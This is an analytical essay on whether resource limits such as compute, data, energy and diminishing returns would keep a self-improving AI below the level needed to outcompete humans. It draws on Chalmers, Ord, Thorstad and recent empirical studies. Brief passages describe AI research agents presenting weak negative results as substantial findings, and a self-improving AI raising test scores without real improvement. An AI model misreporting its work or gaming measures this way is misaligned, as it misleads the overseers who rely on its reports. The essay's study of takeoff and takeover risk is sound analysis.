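# Do Resource Limits on a Self-Improving AI Settle Whether It Could Outcompete Humans?

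## The question and the argument from limits

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do part or all of the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then take on that research. If this makes AI capabilities rise at an accelerating rate, the result is an intelligence explosion. The process requires chips, electricity, data, money and time for experiments. A resource limit is a bound on one of these inputs, and the ceiling is the level of capability at which improvement stops under a given set of limits.

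A ceiling on self-improvement would prevent an AI from outcompeting humans only if it were below the level needed to outcompete them. Outcompeting humans here means winning from them the work, resources or authority that both sides want. Some people argue that a self-improving AI could not do this because there must be a ceiling, but they also need to show that the ceiling is low enough. A car has a top speed, for example, and is still faster than any marathon runner.

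The process is already partly under way. According to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary for policymakers by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the AI company Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems were completing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. But this figure is self-reported, and according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), researchers have no common measure of this kind of automation. The 26% is therefore better evidence that automation is increasing than of how much work is automated.

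### From Good's argument to Chalmers's

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than humans can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also called it fairly probable that the machine would have to be "ultraparallel", performing a great many operations at once, even though computers might pulse a million times faster than the brain.

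Good's reasoning gives a first step up and a reason to expect another. It leaves open how large the steps are and how many of them there will be. The philosopher David Chalmers took up that gap. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, rebuilt the argument around three levels:

- AI is artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human.
- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
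- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He then argued that AI will come, that people or machines will extend it to AI+, and that AI+ will amplify itself to AI++, unless something intervenes at one of these steps. The gap between AI+ and AI++ is enormous, and a system could stop improving anywhere within it. A system that has reached such a ceiling above human ability is a bounded superhuman system.

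The last step of Chalmers's argument rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He says the thesis may fail, and gives an example in which a 10% gain in one generation yields only 5% in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. These gains compound to a total of about 21%, however many generations follow. The loop is recursive, since each system builds a better one without end, but a machine that started level with the best human would never get much more than a fifth beyond that point.

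Now let the thesis hold for a while and then fail. At a steady 10% per generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations, after which the loop may stop for good. Chalmers notes that his argument needs self-amplification only for as many generations as superintelligence requires. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected that no method of building better systems can be extended without limit. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that, for the step from human-level AI to AI+, "small finite extendibility is enough". Both of these loops have a ceiling. One ends a fifth above the best human and the other a hundred times above, so the bare existence of a ceiling tells us nearly nothing. (The percentages assume a scale of intelligence that nobody has. Chalmers concedes that on a rescaled measure, such as a logarithmic one, the argument for an explosion would almost certainly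 fail, and he restricts it to measures that match what people ordinarily mean by the word.)

"Recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are therefore different descriptions, though writers on both sides treat them as the same. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) make a related distinction between bounded self-refinement and open-ended self-improvement. The first improves a system against a fixed outside standard, such as a set of software tests, while the second also changes the standard and the mechanism of improvement. Nearly all the papers they surveyed concern bounded self-refinement. They say that even open-ended self-improvement is limited by computing power, by the need for some outside check on quality, and by the tendency of systems to degrade when they learn from their own output. They add that the most advanced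 work takes place inside the leading laboratories and is visible only through what the laboratories choose to publish.

### Speed, compute and effective compute

Chalmers distinguishes speed from intelligence, so in his terms a machine that thinks the same thoughts twice as fast has not become more intelligent. But faster machines can also help build still faster ones. He quotes a 1996 version of this argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who supposed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work as the workers experience them. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the next takes six months. The intervals add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite. No physical machine could do this, and Yudkowsky later dropped the argument from hardware trends, but it remains the clearest illustration of a loop without resource limits.

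A real self-improvement loop mainly consumes compute, which means either computing work or the capacity to do it. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations, and the capacity in FLOP per second. The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, a thousand chips are three orders of magnitude more than one chip.

How much a laboratory can get done depends on its software as well as its chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. A laboratory that rewrites its programs so that each operation achieves twice as much doubles its effective compute with the same chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* includes this in a model of AI research with two feedback channels. In the first, greater capability increases the share of research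 tasks that AI can perform. In the second, greater efficiency produces more research labour from the same physical compute, which for automated researchers is analogous to population growth. In an explosion driven by software alone, progress would accelerate with no growth in physical compute or in the number of human researchers. A fixed supply of chips therefore still limits a laboratory, but the limit rises as the software improves.

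### The three steps

The argument from limits runs as follows:

1. Every self-improving AI will meet a resource limit.
2. That limit lies below what outcompeting humans requires.
3. So a self-improving AI could not outcompete humans.

Step 1 is common ground. Chalmers, who thinks an explosion is a serious possibility, remarks that most feedback loops in nature die out for lack of resources such as energy, and that this one might too. The paper that GovAI summarises, whose signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, urges governments to prepare for an explosion. It also accepts that hardware constraints, the difficulty of automating everything, and diminishing returns to research could halt or prevent one, as the news site Axios reported and InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»*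 (2026) relayed in Greek. The paper still treats an explosion as a concern because the loop might overcome those limits for long enough to matter.

The argument then depends on step 2, which people often leave out, as the technologist Jeff Hawkins does. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a forum page of objections and replies, reproduces a passage in which he asks us to imagine a computer that can design computers faster than itself. He says it might speed up progress for a while, but there are limits to how big and fast computers can run, and exponential growth needs exponential consumption of matter, energy and time. These claims support step 1. Hawkins adds that such a computer would never lead to machines faster than anything humans could ever build. But people have long built machines that calculate faster than they do, so a machine within that limit could still outperform humans.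 His point has force against unlimited or extremely large intelligence, which was his target, but without step 2 it doesn't show that humans could compete.

The forum essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* does state step 2. Its author, who has a doctorate in computational neuroscience, grants that a limit reached only after AI has used up the universe's resources would come too late to help anyone, but expects the limit to fall at about "our level of knowledge, give or take a magnitude". The author bases this estimate on five constraints. Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, is slowing. Algorithms improve most at first, as sorting methods did between 1956 and 1959, and less afterwards. Most of what humans know is in books and on the internet, and AI developers have already used much of it. New knowledge requires experiments, which are slow. Finally, the world is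 too chaotic for even a vastly cleverer system to predict far ahead.

Slower chips and maturing algorithms are reasons to expect growth to tail off, but not to expect it to do so near human ability. The points about data and experiments do link the ceiling to human ability, and they make the best argument in the essay. If an AI learns from what humans have written, and can get further only by testing ideas at the pace real-world experiments allow, it might well stall near the edge of what humans know.

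Even if the argument succeeds, its conclusion is weaker than step 3. A "magnitude" upward is a factor of ten. The author's guess at the upper limit is a very intelligent human who holds all of human knowledge in mind, and no such human exists. On a fair reading, an AI at that limit would already be AI+. The author allows that AI may become smarter than us, recommends changes to the law to cope with it, and denies only that it would overpower humanity overnight. The essay is a useful argument against a sudden explosion, but citing it to show that AI could not outcompete humans goes beyond what its author claims.

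The discussion below the essay concerns the same point. One commenter agrees that growth will follow an S-shaped curve but expects it to top out at "far stronger than human level". The commenter cites an estimate from the research group Epoch that better algorithms were adding 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, a factor of about 2.5, and argues that better algorithms must be possible because humans learn from far less data than language models do. The author calls the section on algorithms the weakest and concedes that there must be huge efficiency gains somewhere, since the brain runs on about 12 watts, but maintains that the slow growth of knowledge would still limit growth. Both accept step 1 but disagree about where the curve tops out.

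### Room above human ability, and whether an AI would use it

Chalmers accepts that self-improvement cannot go on forever if energy is finite, or if relativity and quantum mechanics are right. But he argues that human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limit, and that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the upper bound of possible intelligence. He argues from plausibility and offers no measurement. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* goes further and asserts, without a calculation, that the physical limits "easily allow the intelligence required to transform the solar system". Estimates of how much computation is possible with the available matter and energy can give the claim stronger support.

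Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that prevents a system from exercising a capacity it has, and he generally counts resource limits as defeaters. In a footnote, he admits that the line is blurry, because a shortage of resources might equally mean that the system never had the capacity. He leaves the matter there because little in his own argument depends on it, but it matters a good deal for the argument from limits. A system might have worked out how to build a much better successor but have no chips to train it on. We could describe that system as incapable of building the successor, or as capable but short of resources. The first description makes the limit sound like a property of the system, even though it comes from the supply of chips and one delivery would change it.

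Enthusiasts, more often than sceptics, make the opposite error of treating a high limit as a reason to think AI will approach it. Proof that physics permits minds a million times more capable than ours would remove one reason to think AI will stay below us, but it would not show that any AI will become such a mind. Humans might be unable to build the first system cleverer than themselves, which Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff. Returns might diminish, as in his 10%, 5%, 2.5% example, and the machine would then stop at a fifth above human level, far below the physical limit. War might interrupt the work, or people might decide to stop it. Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational, because humans or the systems themselves may be unwilling to continue or may prevent others from doing so.

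### What a limit bounds, and where it comes from

So far "limit" has mostly meant a limit on the level of ability. Resources can also limit the speed of improvement or the number of copies of a system that run at once, and a limit on one of these need not limit the others. If every experiment takes a month, progress is slow, but the systems may reach the same level in the end. If chips are scarce, the best system may be brilliant but available to few people. If ability stalls at the level of a competent engineer while chips are plentiful, there could still be enough copies to worry human engineers. GovAI puts today's workforce in frontier AI research at only thousands of people, and suggests that copies running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more.

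Chalmers used speed and copies to answer McDermott. He argued that even if human algorithms are close to the best possible, a being that did in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years would be many levels beyond us. Doing five years of work in a second is a speed-up of about eight orders of magnitude, before counting the hundreds of geniuses. The example shows that a limit on the quality of thought need not limit what a system achieves. But such a system would need an immense amount of compute, so someone who believes chips or energy are tightly limited could reply that this compute would not be available.

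How long a limit lasts depends on its source. Physical limits are permanent and apply to everyone. Limits on supply, such as this year's chips, power stations and usable data, last until somebody builds or finds more, and Chalmers expects AI+ systems to discover new ways of exploiting energy. Limits that people impose can take effect much sooner than either. According to InfoCom, the September 2026 paper proposes caps on how fast capabilities may rise and a power to stop high-stakes experiments. These limits last only while people want them and can enforce them. When Chalmers asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US military might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI or AI+, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

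How self-improvement unfolds depends on the AI's level of ability, its speed, and limits from every source. How far its level could rise above human ability is limited only by physics. The output of a fixed stock of chips and the course of economic competition both depend on the number of copies and on supply. The value of extra intelligence in a given task depends on the AI's level and on what anyone can predict or control. Human decision-makers are displaced when their judgement no longer changes what happens, which depends on the AI's level and speed and on human decisions. A contest for power depends on level, speed and number of copies, and on any limits humans can still enforce.

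## How limits shape self-improvement

A resource limit can stop an AI from improving, or it can only slow the improvement down. Simple growth models keep these effects apart. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines the models that researchers use for self-improving AI and asks what would make growth explosive in each of them. He writes A for some measure of an AI's cognitive capability and begins with this equation:

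dA/dt = kA^r

The left side of the equation is the speed at which capability rises. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how strongly present capability speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, a system twice as capable improves twice as fast, and capability grows exponentially. If r is between 0 and 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, and growth is slower than exponential. If r is greater than 1, capability grows hyperbolically and passes every finite level before a fixed date. Ord calls this singular growth. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite capability, and he treats the equation as one that may fit for a while and then fail.

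Whether r exceeds 1 doesn't settle whether an AI passes human ability, although much of the debate about intelligence explosions focuses on it. Suppose human level is 1 on the scale of A, the system starts at 0.1, and k is 1 with time in years. The system reaches human level after about 1.4 years with r = ½, 2.3 years with r = 1, and nine years with r = 2, one year before its capability becomes infinite under the equation. The r = 2 system takes longest because its feedback is weakest while its capability is low. Using a different k for each case could change the order. But unless something stops it, the system passes human level in every case, even with r = ½, where its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

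### A ceiling in the equation

To give exponential growth a ceiling, Ord subtracts a term that is tiny at first and later cancels the rest:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here K is the ceiling. While A is far below K, the subtracted term has little effect and growth looks exponential. Growth is fastest when A is half of K, then slows towards zero as A approaches K. The result is an S-shaped curve called a logistic curve.

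The table tracks a system under three different ceilings. Human level is 1, the system starts at 0.1, and k is again 1 per year.

| Ceiling K | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Reaches human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.76 | never |
| 1.5 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 1.37 | after about 3.3 years |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 12.9 | after about 2.3 years |

All three systems hit a limit. If outcompeting humans takes at least human-level ability, the argument from limits is right about the system with a ceiling of 0.8 and wrong about the other two. The pace of improvement doesn't change this. If k were ten times smaller, the two systems with higher ceilings would still reach human level, after about 33 and 23 years, and the system with a ceiling of 0.8 never would.

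The early columns also show that a system's early growth is a poor guide to its ceiling. After one year, the best of the three systems is only about a fifth ahead of the worst, although its ceiling is 125 times higher. Real measures of AI capability are too rough to tell such curves apart with confidence. Ord similarly argues that, without strong assumptions about the form of the equation, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that an explosion is under way.

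### Where a ceiling could come from

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even an ideal reasoner would need experiments to gain knowledge, could lose a game that was stacked against it, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems or other agents.
- **Intelligence per unit of resource.** With the best possible hardware and algorithms, an AI would still have only so much matter and energy. The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
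- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may likewise fall far short of what the same compute could achieve.
- **Training data.** The data that developers have, or could gather during the process, contains little about many subjects, especially knowledge that people do not put into words.
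- **Earlier limits.** Flaws in the AI that starts the process may stall it before any of these other limits applies.

The limits of intelligence itself and of intelligence per unit of resource cannot lie below human level, because the human brain is a physical system that reaches that level on very little power. The other four limits, which come from silicon, neural networks, the available data and the design of the first system, could lie below it. Anyone who wants to show that self-improvement will stop short of human ability therefore has to argue from those four. People can change all of them, and so can a machine that is good enough at research.

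A self-improving AI might grow so large and complex that each further change becomes harder to make, which could stop its improvement long before it was the best of its kind. Ord notes that some writers instead assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and describe the result as all-knowing or perfectly rational.

### A floor on the time each round takes

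So far capability has risen smoothly, but self-improvement really goes in rounds, because each AI has to finish building its successor before the successor can start work. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. He compares the process to the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second long.

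If each round of self-improvement takes at least some minimum time, singular growth, which reaches infinity by a finite date, is impossible, because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount, however large. Yudkowsky's loop of ever-quicker doublings reaches infinity only because the time per round shrinks towards zero, which Ord thinks is very unlikely to be possible in reality. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI can revise its scaffold, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools, within seconds, but such revisions would probably soon stop producing gains if the model itself stayed the same.

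Suppose each round of self-improvement takes at least three months and raises capability by 50%. A system that starts at a tenth of human level could pass human level after six rounds, or 18 months. If each round instead adds a tenth of human level, the system could still reach human level after nine rounds, or 27 months. A limit on the pace of research makes infinite capability impossible, but it does not affect whether capability stops below human level.

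Ord finds it plausible that both kinds of limit would apply. As AI takes over more of the research, rounds become shorter and growth accelerates. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a fast exponential, which flattens into an S-curve as the system nears its ceiling. He adds that AI could be dangerous even without this acceleration. If it only made research ten times faster, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

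### Ideas that get harder to find

Diminishing returns to research are perhaps the best-supported reason to expect growth to slow. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. The semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014, while its research productivity fell eighteenfold. Thorstad argues that returns diminish because of the problems themselves rather than the people working on them, so handing the research to machines would not prevent the decline.

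Economists have a standard way to write this down, which Ord applies to AI:

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

In this version, A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The higher β is, the faster ideas become harder to find. λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. When λ is below 1, twice as many researchers achieve less than twice as much. With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth is slower than exponential.

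But an AI laboratory need not have a fixed number of researchers. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A then becomes 1 + λ − β, and growth is explosive if λ is larger than β. Ord's calculation partly addresses Thorstad's argument, though Ord does not mention him. Moore's law continued despite an eighteenfold fall in research productivity because the industry kept adding people and money. Automated research might supply its own extra labour, but whether that would be enough depends on λ and β, and nobody knows either value well.

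If it were not enough, growth would slow without stopping. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.6, for example, efficiency would eventually grow with the fifth power of time, which is slower than exponential growth but has no upper bound. Ord notes that in these standard models diminishing returns alone cannot stop growth. Chalmers's gains of 10%, 5% and 2.5% do approach a ceiling, because each gain is half the one before. Returns that diminish extremely steeply would also amount to a ceiling in practice, since efficiency could rise forever and still take longer than the age of the universe to double. Diminishing returns can therefore occur with or without a ceiling, and evidence that research is getting harder does not show which case applies to AI.

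Thorstad also argues that intelligence rises much more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues (2022) in which exponential increases in compute brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration. For chess, at least, this result depends on the scale used to measure skill. Ord points out that a player's Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, the odds of beating a given opponent, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in those odds. Even with linear gains in Elo, chess programs overtook the best human players.

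Thorstad also argues from bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can become arbitrarily fast and one-tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. This is a serious objection to predictions of a thousandfold acceleration. It is less reassuring for human competitors, because a tenfold acceleration of AI research would still fit a decade of progress into a year.

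The difference comes from what Thorstad is arguing against, the hypothesis that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He calculates that intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is too slow for an explosion. At that pace, a system at half of human level would match humans in two years. His argument makes a sudden leap to superintelligence less likely, but it is compatible with an AI that gradually passes humans and then slows down.

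### When researchers outnumber experiments

The calculation that allows for an intelligence explosion assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even if the laboratory has no extra chips for their experiments. That depends on how far labour can replace compute. A larger research staff can replace some compute by choosing more carefully among ideas, designing better experiments and learning more from small trial runs. Sceptics answer that researchers must eventually test their ideas in large, expensive runs.

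Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. With an elasticity of 2.58, laboratories would use about six times as much compute per researcher. With an elasticity of zero, they would not change the ratio, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute and has no use for more. Inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

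Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what each case means for a laboratory whose AI can fully replace human researchers and whose supply of chips stays the same. In the symbols used above, algorithms improve explosively under these conditions:

- If compute and labour are substitutes, λ must be larger than β, as in Ord's calculation.
- If the elasticity is exactly 1, λ(1−γ) must be larger than β, where γ is the weight of compute in research. The more research depends on compute, the harder this condition is to meet.
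- If compute and labour are complements, β must be negative, which means that ideas must get easier to find as research advances.

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whether an explosion is possible therefore depends largely on whether the elasticity is above or below 1.

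To estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, giving 27 observations that each cover one firm in one year. They compared changes in the ratio of research compute to staff with changes in the ratio of wages to compute prices. This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes the two inputs strong substitutes. But useful experiments may need to grow with the leading models, so they ran a second version that replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of a leading model that a laboratory can run. The elasticity came out at −0.10. Their theory does not allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

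The same data therefore support opposite answers, and the data are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute in every firm and every year. They warn that this could badly distort the second estimate especially, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed. Their staff counts mix researchers with other employees, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions it changes the inputs from substitutes to complements.

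If the pessimistic estimate is right and compute is the bottleneck, total research effort in Whitfill and Wu's equation levels off no matter how many AI researchers the laboratory runs. That effort still produces better algorithms year after year, so the bottleneck prevents an explosion in algorithm quality but sets no upper limit on that quality. Whitfill and Wu assume, rather than estimate, how much ability those algorithms would give an AI.

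### Whether the loop sustains itself today

Another approach is to measure the strength of the whole loop. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and eight co-authors do this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

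They estimate that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more efficient algorithms, since both have roughly tripled each year. Algorithms that are 1% more efficient add about 0.065 points to the index. If each additional point raised research productivity by 15%, those 0.065 points would raise it by about 1%, matching the original increase in effort, and growth would sustain itself. If each point raised productivity by more than 15%, growth would accelerate.

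Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per index point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher on the index than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded, while 15% per point would have required a gain of more than ninefold. At 9%, an initial increase of 1% leads to a further increase of about 0.6%, and each later round adds less.

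Cunningham and colleagues say that the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, so the true return may be well under 9%. They also expect the return to rise, because recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. The threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but one of the existing estimates they list is tenfold. Using that figure in their formula, with everything else unchanged, would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI grew a hundredfold in six months, which suggests that effort may be growing faster than the calculation assumes. The comparison of 9% with 15% is the best public attempt to answer the question, but it is too uncertain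 to rely on heavily.

METR has found a more specific weakness in today's self-improvement loop. It had AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, search for ways to train a small language model faster. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending, while spending on human labour kept producing gains for longer. The agents ran into diminishing returns, as in Thorstad's pond, but the human results show that there were still improvements to find.

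AI can keep improving even if the loop falls short of the threshold. In the calculation, outside inputs stay constant, but Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year and that the staff of leading laboratories has been doubling or tripling. Capability rose by those 16 points while the loop was, on their estimate, too weak to sustain itself. Shortages of electricity or money, or political opposition, could slow the growth of these inputs. In the first three months of 2026, developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects because of local resistance.

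In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which fixed compute creates a ceiling. Some evidence suggests that better algorithms help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version, capability stops rising once there is too little compute to benefit from further improvements in the algorithms. This ceiling is proportional to the square of the training compute, so ten times the compute would raise it a hundredfold. They add that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because compute kept growing, and that a laboratory with a fixed supply might look for better ways to use small runs. Their equation does not determine whether the ceiling for today's supply of chips is above or below human ability.

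### What laboratories report and what an outside test found

Most of the evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Besides the fourfold gain and the 26% of research that Anthropic says Claude can do with only high-level supervision, the company reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, and says Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks.

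All of these figures are self-reported, and they measure different things. Writing more code does not necessarily mean making more progress, and people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. METR's survey of technical workers, also self-reported, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times rather than four. When Joel Becker and colleagues at METR measured experienced programmers' productivity in 2025, they found that AI had reduced it. The models have improved a great deal since, and the reported gains have risen from survey to survey, so the upward trend is more believable than any single figure.

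Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a rare outside test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published, so the agent could not look up the findings. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional compute for experiments and full access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions. The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of two and one out of six.

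The agents were held back by a lack of judgement about what was worth doing, rather than a lack of resources. Both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent and hours to spare, although their papers did not meet even their own standard. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Dozens of rounds of automated review identified many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. More compute would not obviously have helped. Their lack of judgement fits the last item on Ord's list, a limit in the starting system itself.

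Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test for one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own software for running it, and saw nearly all the same failures. The result is good evidence that the leading models of mid-2026 could not replace AI researchers on projects of this kind. But the field is moving fast, and the result doesn't show whether the next few generations of models will have the same weakness.

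The studies of substitution, feedback and research agents all bear on whether growth continues and how fast. Explosive growth needs a strong feedback loop, less resource-intensive substitutes for experiments, and agents with good judgement, and there is real doubt about each. Slower growth could still take AI past human ability, but later and with more human help. Ruling that out would require finding the ceiling on AI ability, which none of these studies estimates.

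### When one measure outruns the rest

The converse error is to treat unlimited growth on some measure as proof that AI will surpass humans in general. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right fails about once in a hundred tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right fails about once in a thousand. As reliability approaches 100%, the average time between failures goes to infinity. A graph of this measure would look like an intelligence explosion, even though the system had only gone from nearly perfect to perfect at certain tasks.

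METR's time horizon measures the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, where length is the time a skilled human would need. Ord points out that even an infinite horizon would show only that the AI never fails at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. The AI might still be unoriginal or slow to learn from new experience. He makes a similar point about effective compute. Recent progress owes a lot to training on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. On other problems, performance might level off even with unlimited compute.

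Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capabilities feed back into the loop, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while broad capabilities and economic output rose slowly or stalled. They consider an acceleration of narrow capabilities more likely in the near term than of broad ones, with rapid advances in software, mathematics and games but slow progress in messier work. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed the same unevenness within AI research itself. They could write and run the code but could not judge whether the results were worth publishing.

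*The Goodhart Singularity*, an opinion essay by Tom Reed (2026), gives a reason why the gap might persist. Reed argues that AI systems become good at what they can practise, and that for most work the material for practice does not exist. The internet is full of computer code, which is the work itself, but for negotiation or management it has mostly descriptions and advice. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. He adds that an AI improving itself inside a data centre could check its progress at such work only by its test scores, which it could raise without getting better at the real task. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. Even today, Reed notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that automatic graders accept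 on a well-known coding test.

This is a better argument for a ceiling below human level than finite resources alone, because it ties the ceiling to something that humans have and an isolated AI lacks. Reed admits that part of it is a guess, and much of it rests on analogy. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a possible way around the ceiling. A narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples and to keep learning while in use, which would quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress. Reed replies that more efficient learning does not help where there are no data, and that an AI could not tell which way of learning was best without a wide range of real problems to test it on.

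Even if Reed is right, the limit applies only to an AI that stays in the laboratory. He still expects superintelligence to come, but more slowly, as companies put AI to work throughout the economy and collect the experience it lacks. He thinks that businesses and governments with records of real work have more power over the pace of AI than they realise, and that the limit rises each time one of them gives an AI a new kind of work to practise.

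## How far above human ability the physical limits lie

A physical limit is permanent, unlike a shortage of data or chips. If physics allowed only slightly more ability than humans already have, step 2 of the argument from limits would be nearly true and would stay that way. Nobody can directly measure how far human ability is from the physical limit, but physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. Comparing that minimum with the energy that chips and the brain use gives a rough idea of how much room for improvement remains.

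### The least energy a computation can use

Landauer's limit is the least heat a computer can give off when it erases one bit, a single 0 or 1. The bit could have either value before the erasure but only one afterwards, so the computer has fewer possible states. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to fall, so the surroundings must gain some, which they do by absorbing heat. The minimum is kT ln 2 joules per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule could erase roughly 3 × 10²⁰ bits.

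Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a note from a research group that studies advanced AI, converts this into a limit on chips. An operation on two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought allows a little more for the steps in between and rounds the total to 10 erasures per FLOP:

3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule ÷ 10 erasures per FLOP = 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule

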